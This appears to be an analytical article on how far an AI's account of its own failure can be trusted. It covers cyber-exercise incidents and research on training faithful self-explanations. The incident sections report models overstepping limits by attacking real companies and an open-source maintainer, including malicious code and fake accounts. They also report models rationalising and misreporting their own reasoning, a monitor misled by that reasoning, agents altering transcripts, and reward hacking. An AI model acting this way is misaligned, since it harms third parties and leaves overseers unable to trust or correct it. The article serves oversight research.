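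Fresh instances of Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, so lack of ability doesn't explain the original's mistake. Something in the context made the difference, but we can't tell what from this comparison. The researchers asked the fresh instances directly about realism, while the original was busy with a task. Only the original had read the prompt, which falsely stated that it had no internet access and gave it a good reason to expect a simulation.

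For example, suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each observation is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one observation, a simulation is still 33 times as likely. A fresh instance could correctly call that observation evidence of the real internet, while the original instance could still reasonably believe it was in a simulation. After five independent observations, the odds are 3⁵ to 99, or about five to two in favour of the real internet.

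Actual observations aren't independent, since a good simulation would get many details right at once. But Mythos 5 made hundreds of observations and never systematically tested whether the internet was real, so the prompt doesn't adequately explain the whole gap. Giving fresh instances the prompt and the evidence, but not the model's earlier actions, would show how much of the gap the prompt explains.

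### Answers that shifted with the audience

The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. Mythos 5 had meanwhile gathered more evidence that the internet was real, so it should have acknowledged the possibility more often.

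The model's accounts changed again after a compaction, the process that replaces a long transcript with a summary when the context window fills up. After the second compaction, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects about 40% of the time. The compaction had changed the text the model was reading but nothing in the outside world.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that no operator would read (27% of answers) than when they asked an ordinary question (13%). Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. That is plausible, but a promise of privacy may also lead a model to mention doubts to which it gives little weight, so the private answers aren't necessarily more truthful.

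When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2% without any new evidence.

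At least one answer in such a pair can't be an honest report of what the model believed. The contradictions don't show which answer that is, or whether Mythos 5 held any stable belief. They also depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often produced a different account from a pointed question about the internet.

### Weak signs in the activations

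Anthropic then looked for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Another tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real.

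The descriptions also suggested rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the tool may only have been describing an argument for continuing that the model was writing. These tools can also produce false descriptions. Because they read activations without changing them, they can't show that a hidden doubt affected what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

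Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most of its four methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking seems wrong for finding a cause. Both methods depend on the model identifying why it acted and reporting the reason faithfully, and relying on the chain of thought led to the July mistake. Resampling can produce evidence that contradicts the model's account, though it has its own problems, including simulated tool results and transcripts that already contain bad behaviour.

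Mythos 5's account also misled another model. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### A model that admitted bias

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was partway through its exercise when the test environment shut down its target machine on schedule. While looking for the machine, the model reached the public internet and spent roughly 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real. It decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet and broke into a neighbouring system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

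That one transcript suggests that the model attacked only what it thought was fake, but when Anthropic re-ran it from the point where it recognised that the situation was real, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when the company name was fictitious, and it always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. Its stated belief therefore affected its behaviour, but it was mostly luck that it stopped in the original run.

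The model criticised its own reasoning much more readily than Mythos 5 did. It was told in a user message that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and was asked whether that was biased. All of its answers conceded at least some bias, 60% conceded it fully, and 28% also concluded that the internet was real. The admission fits the other evidence, since fresh instances took 66% of the observations as signs of the real internet, while the model had taken only 31% that way.

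But the question contained the diagnosis, so the model could be right just by agreeing. Anthropic also asked other models about bias in the incident transcripts. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which hadn't written the reasoning, admitted bias almost every time. Mythos 5 admitted it about 23% of the time for its own transcript and 37% for the research model's. A fair test would also include transcripts with sound reasoning, to catch models that admit bias whenever someone alleges it.

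One experiment showed that the attack happened partly because the model had no way to end an impossible task without penalty. Anthropic changed the instructions to allow this and restarted the model from different points in the incident. From the point where it discovered that its target was down, the model gave up within four turns every time. From the later point where it had debated whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. Developers can fix this problem with the task much more easily than they can fix biased reasoning.

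### A model whose reason held up better

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different reason for attacking a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It had broken into the company's application and downloaded and altered user records. It didn't call the company simulated. When questioned during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system.

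In resampling, signs that Opus 4.7 lacked permission stopped it from acting, but further proof that the company was real did not. Both results would be expected if the model had acted because it thought it had permission.

| Added to the transcript | Only read from the real site | Tried to alter data, bypass a login or scan | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
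| Banner saying access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| User message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is the closest match in the three incidents between a model's account and the results of intervention. The match doesn't prove the account is correct, because a notice forbidding access might also stop a model that had never thought about permission. In re-runs of key moments, Opus 4.7's reasoning raised ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time, so it may have acted on an assumption that it put into words only when asked.

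When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that nobody had. That corrected its claim to have permission, but a mistaken assumption was still the likely cause, since a model can act on one and give it up when questioned.

### No single cause in training

Anthropic also searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning. It first ran its models through twelve simulated scenarios designed to provoke it and scored them from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 had a median of 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had medians of 1. Several older models did worse than Mythos 5. Yet one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs of a simulated version of the incidents, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Biased reasoning, as measured here, therefore can't fully explain what made Mythos 5 unusual.

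Milder examples appeared during reinforcement learning. A classifier flagged them in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, a decline which suggests that the rewards did not encourage the habit. A narrower pattern, excusing reckless acts because the environment was simulated, occurred in about 0.025% of episodes. It was concentrated in certain tasks that involved using websites or applications on screen, and in some of these tasks the intended solution was unavailable. The environments were in fact simulated, and Anthropic suggests that extensive training in such environments may incline models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

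The strongest evidence comes from a retraining experiment. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through reinforcement learning and trained it on more tasks that teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when there is a legitimate obstacle. This variant had a median bias score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. The experiment shows that such training would have reduced the bias, but it doesn't show what caused the bias, and Anthropic reports no definitive root cause.

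### The UK replay

Another incident occurred in July 2026, during a similar exercise in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

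The model's stated reason was slightly different in this case. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but the model still treated the developers as characters in the exercise. In August, AISI said it was not yet sure how far the model had believed they were characters, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

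Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI with simulated tools. Mythos 5 resumed from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Even with 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

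So the model could describe the situation correctly when asked and then act as if its description were false. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often did the same when the question was whether an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between description and action was clear in just three Claude models, including Mythos 5.

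The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness should sometimes have produced errors in the other direction.

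Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. In 18 of 25 runs, another model that reviewed only the tool results judged that they pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they pointed towards a link in only one run. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that Mythos 5's conclusions depended partly on whether they would let it finish the task.

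The maintainer in the replay really was simulated, but this probably didn't produce the main result, because Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of runs. The findings agree well with Anthropic's, although the two teams shared and discussed their work, so the findings aren't fully independent. Anthropic also judged the AISI case more harshly than it had judged its own incidents in its July account. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported that Anthropic described the model's conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

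### When the transcript is wrong

All of these checks assume that the transcript accurately records what the model did, but sometimes it doesn't. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three researchers work for the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made parts of the record inaccurate, though only on a small scale. An investigator who resampled from one of those parts would be starting from an inaccurate account of what the agent did.

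## Can training make self-diagnosis accurate?

When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 transcript, it found causes that the model's own account had left out. Results like these can also be used as training labels. Researchers intervene to measure what a model's behaviour depended on, then train the model to report it. The CREDIT method used this approach to teach small models to name any information that had changed their answer. Other methods differ mainly in where the labels come from and what the training rewards.

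The correct diagnosis depends on the model, unlike the answer to a sum. A hint that misleads one model may have no effect on another, or on the same model after a little more training.

### Admitting that a cue was decisive

*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested mistakes directly. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues that always pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a cue changed Llama's answer but didn't appear in its reasoning, a Claude model took the reasoning Llama had written for the same question without the cue and edited it to say that the cue was changing the conclusion. The researchers then trained Llama on the edited reasoning, a method they call verbalization fine-tuning.

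This training used only two kinds of cue. On five other kinds, Llama disclosed the influence in 43% of the answers that a cue had changed, up from 8%. The researchers then imitated a flawed training process by rewarding Llama for following the cues. It learned to follow them almost every time and disclosed this in 94% of cases, although the rewards depended only on its answers. Without verbalization fine-tuning, it learned the same habit but disclosed it only about 11% of the time. Undisclosed cue-following therefore made up 6% of responses with the fine-tuning and 88% without it.

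In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) base their training on the prediction test. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning on a question with a cue and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning up to ten times, stopping when the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

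In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user and justified its answer on moral grounds. After training, it gave the same answer, but its reasoning contained an argument that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, followed by a plan to "adjust my response to align with your perspective". Training made the model's account of its answer more accurate, but the model was still just as deferential.

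That is all the reward requires. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which also uses the prediction test, gives the example of a model that says it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but an accurate statement of it would let an overseer predict needless refusals.

In Hase and Potts's experiment, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% after. The false alarm rate after training was below 3%, so balanced accuracy was at least 0.92. Training on one set of exam questions also improved disclosure on three other sets.

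The gains were much smaller without planted cues. When the simulator predicted answers to related questions, such as one asking for the "least" instead of the "most", its accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning had become more informative. Hase and Potts also found that training on cues didn't carry over to related questions, or vice versa.

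### Detecting a cause without disclosing it

A model can learn to detect a cause and still leave it out of its explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted single words into questions and checked whether the answer changed. For instance, a model might say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report because he wanted to help, but say that he wanted to take credit if the word "secretly" is added before "stayed late".

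The researchers first trained two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. If both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.54 means being right about 77% of the time. But when asked to explain their decisions, these models often wrote that the word hadn't affected them.

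Cheah and colleagues then rewarded the explanations. They gave an explanation 1 point if it mentioned a word that had changed the decision or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between a word's influence and its appearance in the explanation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. This carried over to new sets of questions but only slightly to new kinds of cue. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.18 on opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen showed no transfer to them.

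### Could another model explain it as well?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took their training labels from interpretability experiments. In one, they moved Qwen3-8B's activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" (activation patching), recorded whether its answer changed, and trained a copy of Qwen to predict the result. In another task, the copy had to predict how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data to see whether it could explain Qwen equally well.

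| Exactly correct predictions about Qwen | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of transplanting activations | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

The trained copy of Qwen did better than Llama on both tasks, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But the copy was explaining the original model, which stayed fixed, and not itself.

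The advantage may also have a simple explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without a hint by answering the question itself. Llama's own answer is a less reliable guide because the two models have different knowledge.

In a third task, models had to describe what an internal pattern in Llama-3.1-8B responds to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76%, about the same as its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, at 77%. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74% at best. Similar internals seem to help more than size does, so a closely related model might explain a failure about as well as the model that failed.

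### When explanations follow the model

Training a model to explain its decisions can also change how it makes them, leaving the training labels out of date. Cheah and colleagues computed their labels before training and didn't measure how far the models' decisions drifted afterwards. An explanation that matches those labels may therefore describe how the model used to behave. Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* lists these shifting labels as a main obstacle to this kind of training at scale, since someone would have to keep generating new ones. However, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that old labels can work surprisingly well.

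They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. At the same time, they penalised it for departing from its original answers. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = E + λD

where E measures how badly the model predicts the recorded explanations, D measures how far its answers have drifted from the original model's, and λ sets how much drift counts.

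Training still changed some of the model's answers. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. According to the answer key, removing the hint would still change the answer, and a model that had only learned to imitate the key would repeat this. But where the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. Over all the test questions, they matched its own behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5% of the time. The pattern was the same when models judged who was at fault in stories from Reddit, and when they decided whether to refuse requests from users in different roles.

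No label described the new behaviour, so imitating the labels can't explain the result. Guo and colleagues also checked whether the new behaviour was just easier to describe. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the drifted model's answers and explanations. The copy explained the drifted model correctly in 78.5% of cases, compared with 88% when the drifted model explained itself.

Activation patching suggests that the trained model explains its answer by reusing the computation behind it. Edits that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89 across the places edited, compared with 0.20 in the original model. The evidence is weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, which it has to predict, because the link appeared there in only one of the two directions of editing.

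The effect depends on the labels staying close enough to the model's current behaviour during training. Without the penalty on drift, the model's behaviour matched the original in only about 54% of cases, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. To test this more directly, the researchers regenerated the labels at every step so that a chosen share were true of the current model. When at least 70% were true, the model explained itself better than it explained the original. At 60% or below, it explained both poorly.

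That threshold doesn't always hold. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with explanations of Qwen's own behaviour in only 53% of cases. Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's explanations may have done less harm than random errors because both models often respond to the same features of a question. The two experiments also used different training settings. In another test, larger adjustments at each training step increased the drift and widened the gap in the model's favour, which the researchers count as evidence against their hypothesis.

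The most useful result for a developer is that the model could also explain behaviour it learned later. The researchers trained Qwen to answer nonsense questions, such as ones about a "sorvian crystal specimen", while training it to explain only its answers to ordinary questions. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions, although it had never seen an explanation of one. Its explanations also matched changes in its behaviour caused by training on warm, empathetic replies, which makes models more likely to agree with users. If this holds more widely, a model could report side effects of training without anyone preparing labels for them.

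However, all of these questions named the suspected cause. The model had to say what would happen without the hint, but it never had to identify the hint as a possible cause on its own. Some hints were right and others wrong, and the study didn't report explanations of mistakes separately.

### Confessing without explaining

In 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a different kind of training called confessions. After finishing a task, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, training scores this report only for honesty, and admitting a violation increases the reward. The researchers trained GPT-5 this way, adding the confession step 25% of the time, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

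The model also keeps whatever reward it earned by cheating on the task. The researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in. Hiding a violation earns the model no extra reward, as long as the grader can recognise an honest report.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those in which it broke its instructions. If it had broken them in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to one violation in five. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that in some tests of cheating, the model confessed to nearly 90% of its violations.

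Confessing to a mistake is different from explaining its cause. Replit's agent did both when it admitted to running unauthorised commands and blamed panic. Confession training, as OpenAI describes it, rewards a model for faithfully reporting what it did. A model could therefore receive the full reward for "I deleted the failing test" without identifying why it did so.

The method also depends on the model noticing its error. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* notes that a model can't confess to a false statement it believes is true, and that missed confessions come mostly from confusion rather than deception. The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the method on a model with about 8 billion weights and found that honest confessions relied heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. Confession training is therefore least useful for ordinary mistakes that the model fails to recognise.

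Researchers have taken a similar approach to hidden objectives, which are goals that a model pursues without telling the user. They trained a model to admit factual mistakes in its earlier answers, then gave it tasks with a secret second goal written into its instructions. When they questioned it afterwards, it was more likely to reveal the goal, even though the training had covered only factual mistakes. But the goal was in its instructions, so the model could disclose it without having to work it out. A goal acquired in training leaves no such text, and the introspection adapter missed this kind of goal.

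### From planted hints to everyday prompts

Researchers use planted hints because they then know in advance which text to remove. In ordinary prompts, most edits teach a model little about itself. Changing a random word usually has no effect, and changing "France" to "Germany" in a question about capitals has an effect anyone could predict. Belinda Li makes the same point about the prompt "Paris is the capital of". A model can say that "Paris" matters more than "the" without examining anything it did.

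One group of researchers searched for prompt edits with surprising effects. They ran models on thousands of prompts from real conversations, 10 to 30 times each, and had an AI agent pick out responses that seemed strange. The agent then edited each of those prompts repeatedly until it found what caused the behaviour. In one case, a Gemma model kept misreading the range of numbers that a simple function could produce. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error almost disappeared. Training for self-diagnosis needs examples like this, where the mistake occurred naturally and an intervention established its cause.

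The researchers used these investigations to train models in two ways. Some models learned to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. They improved in every test, including one with planted hints, which were absent from training. Others learned to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is closer to what a user wants. Only the larger of two Qwen models, with 397 billion weights, improved noticeably at explaining the influence of hints. Its score rose from 0.59 to 0.68, where 0.5 is about chance. These explanations helped weak outside models predict the effects of edits but made strong ones less accurate at it.

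The group also trained Llama to predict Qwen's behaviour, and it did as well as Qwen itself. Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. Li and colleagues had found a large advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models, and nobody has established why the results conflict. Li's hint task may have let the copy of Qwen answer the question again for itself, whereas there is no such direct way to work out how an edit to an everyday prompt will change a long reply. The trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had simply read the transcripts.

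### Learning the cause or learning the test

The main worry about this training is that a model may learn to give accounts that score well without learning what caused its behaviour. The simplest way would be to blame the cue every time. Turpin and colleagues saw this develop while rewarding Llama for following cues. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.77, then fell to 0.57 as it began mentioning the cue almost every time. By then it also followed the cue almost every time, so its admissions were nearly all true. But they no longer helped anyone tell which answers the cue had changed, and a model with this habit would make false admissions wherever cues mattered less often. The admissions also became vaguer. Early on, Llama often named the answer it would have given without the cue, but later it mostly just noted that it had a hint.

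Careful scoring can prevent the crudest form of gaming, in which a model mentions every possible cause. Cheah and colleagues used equal numbers of influential and irrelevant insertions, so a model that mentioned all of them or none would have scored zero. They also found no sign that their models copied large parts of the question to make sure they included the right word.

A subtler shortcut is to learn which kinds of cue usually influence answers. Hase and Potts found a possible case of this with cues against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt marking one option as incorrect. Training raised the combined score for hits and correct rejections from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. A model that had learned to check what its answer depended on should have improved on both. Hase and Potts suggest that the cause may instead be language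 models' general difficulty with negation, which would be a narrower problem.

Introspective coupling is the best evidence that training can teach models to do more than reproduce the answers they were trained on, because the models gave accurate explanations that contradicted those answers. It doesn't show that they would identify an unfamiliar cause, and the results from everyday prompts suggest that they often wouldn't.

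Training can also make explanations and behaviour agree by changing the behaviour. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gains may have come from this. Belinda Li recommends doing it deliberately, for instance by training a medical model to say that it ignores users' suggestions in the hope that it will then ignore them. This could make the model safer and its future explanations more accurate. But if a user's suggestion caused a wrong diagnosis before the retraining, the model would explain that error incorrectly if it said that it ignores suggestions.

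## How much weight should an overseer give an AI's account of its failure?

When an AI system fails, its own explanation is often the first evidence available and the easiest to get. Training may have made that explanation more accurate, but the overseer, meaning whoever has to act on it, rarely knows by how much. One sensible approach is to treat the explanation as testimony and weigh it by how much more often the model gives such an account when it is true than when it is false.

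### What one statement is worth

Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio. If a model names a cause in a share t of the cases where the cause mattered and in a share f of the cases where it didn't, then

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × t/f

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 named a user's suggestion as a cause of its answer in 55% of cases where the suggestion mattered and 23% of cases where it didn't. Suppose an overseer starts with a 30% chance that a suggestion caused a particular answer. In 1,000 such cases, the suggestion matters in 300, and GPT-5.5 names it in 165 of those and in 161 of the other 700. GPT-5.5 is therefore right in 165 of the 326 cases where it names the suggestion, which raises the overseer's estimate from 30% to about 51%. If GPT-5.5 doesn't name the suggestion, the estimate falls to about 20%.

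The same calculation for other models, again starting from 30%, gives very different results.

| Model | Names it when it mattered | Names it when it did not | Chance after a statement | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 32% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 68% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B after CREDIT training | 68% | 10% | 74% | 13% |

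A statement from GPT-5 mini barely changes the estimate. An admission from Claude Opus 5.5 is stronger evidence than one from GPT-5.5, even though Claude Opus 5.5 has lower balanced accuracy (0.54 against 0.66), because it names a suggestion five times as often when the suggestion mattered as when it didn't. Its failure to name a suggestion is almost no evidence either way. The 68% figure is rough because Claude Opus 5.5 made only about a dozen correct admissions.

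The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. Across the whole study, suggestions changed GPT-5.5's answer in only about 8% of prompts. A statement crediting the suggestion raises that probability to just 17%, so most such statements were false. The statement also matters little when the starting probability is very high. If a wrong answer exactly matches the user's wrong suggestion, an overseer might already put the chance that the suggestion caused it at 90%. In such cases GPT-5.5 blames the suggestion 69% of the time when it mattered and 54% when it didn't, so its statement raises the probability to only 92%.

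### Why the rates do not carry over

These figures apply to one kind of cause, presented in one way. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro never credited an answer key that hadn't affected its answer, so on that record a statement naming the key would be close to proof that the key mattered. When a neutral note gave the answer, the model credited the note 100% of the time if it had mattered and 96% of the time if it hadn't. An overseer who saw a 30% chance that the note mattered would raise that estimate only to 31% after the model credited it.

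The weight an account deserves also depends on how the question is worded. With the study's standard instruction, Qwen3-14B named 81% of the suggestions that influenced its answers and 21% of those that didn't. With a stricter instruction to name only information without which its answer would have been different, it named 97% and 46%. If an overseer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a suggestion influenced the answer, the model naming it should raise that to 62% under the standard instruction but only 47% under the stricter one, even though the stricter one was meant to make the model more careful.

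Other studies found similar variation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 models and found that faithfulness depended on where and how a cue reached the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations removed 43% of observers' prediction errors for a set of diabetes cases but only 6% for moral dilemmas. An overseer also should not assume that a specially trained model's rates hold outside its training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that most such training uses one known cue and one expected effect.

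In all the experiments that produced these rates, the researchers chose the possible cause. An agent asked why it deleted a folder can choose among hundreds of possible causes, and nobody has measured how often it names each one falsely. The overseer then has to estimate the ratio by asking how likely the model would be to give this account if it were false. A model would say "I forgot to carry the 1" about almost any wrong sum, so the ratio is close to 1. The same goes for the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. A model is less likely to say "The table on page 12 has the 2024 figure under a 2025 heading" if it isn't true, and the overseer can open the document and check.

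### What should change the weight

An account deserves more weight if it correctly predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. An overseer can test this by asking the model to edit the input so that its decision would change, then running the edited input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used this test and found that larger models' edits changed their decisions more reliably. However, guiding the models with a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to what people would have chosen, but less faithful. An overseer who keeps prompting for a clearer explanation may therefore get one that is more convincing but less accurate.

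Some evidence suggests that a model's explanations help others predict its behaviour, particularly when its original answer was wrong. People and AI judges tend to assume that a model will repeat its original answer. According to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations reduced this tendency, most noticeably when that answer was wrong. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions, so an explanation that helps predict the model's response to one set of changes may help less with another.

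An account deserves less weight if it changes with the wording of the question or the supposed audience, as Claude Mythos 5's did when researchers told it that its answer was a private note. Consistency counts in an account's favor less than inconsistency counts against it, because a model can repeat the same textbook explanation every time without using any information about the error.

An overseer can also check the account by giving the transcript to a fresh instance of the model and asking it to explain the failure. If the fresh instance gives the same explanation, the transcript supports it, but the failing model's own account added little. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations borrowed from other models helped observers almost as much as a model's own. If the two accounts differ, the original instance may have information that the transcript lacks, or it may be defending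 a course it had already taken. The overseer can then test the points on which they disagree.

The overseer should also ask what the model gains if people believe it. If graders in training accepted "the test was broken" as an excuse for failing a task, the model will tend to offer that excuse whether or not it is true, which makes the excuse weaker evidence. Another model may not catch a false excuse, since weaker AI judges are also too ready to blame the task. An admission that counts against the model is normally better evidence, but not if training rewarded apologies or the question already contained the accusation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open whether explanations that are faithful in ordinary use remain so when a model has a reason to mislead.

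### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

Asking five copies of GPT-5.5 may add little certainty over asking one, because the copies have the same weights and therefore the same habits. If GPT-5.5 blames the suggestion because it usually blames suggestions in questions of this type, all five copies will do so. In the extreme case, the first statement raises the chance that the suggestion was the cause from 30% to 51%, and the other four add nothing. If the copies' errors were independent and all five named the suggestion, the overseer could multiply the odds by 2.4 five times, which would raise the chance from 30% to about 97%.

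*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) points out that several speakers who agree may all be relying on one source, and tests how language models handle such evidence in 500 scenarios. When the researchers varied a cue such as a source's reliability, some models hardly changed their decisions and others reversed them almost completely. An overseer who has another model weigh the accounts therefore needs to check that the model doesn't count the same source several times.

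Asking several copies of the model the same question is still a useful test of whether its answer is stable. If three copies cite the suggestion as the cause and two cite a misread date, the overseer knows not to rely on whichever answer came first. A model from another developer gives a somewhat better second opinion, though it probably learned from much of the same text. Evidence that doesn't depend on any model's account, such as a server log or a rerun, is better confirmation.

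### How explanations affect their readers

Estimating an account's reliability correctly won't help if reading the account makes people worse at finding errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect, but with explanations of answers that people didn't yet know to be right or wrong, not diagnoses of past mistakes.

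In the first study, 27 people solved puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the image, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

In the second study, separate groups of 20 people saw different kinds of support for similar puzzles. Each person solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four. In those cases, people who read a fluent explanation rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw only the AI's probability for each option. The overall test across the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), so this difference could be due to chance. The two groups also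 saw answers from different AI systems, which may have made different kinds of mistakes.

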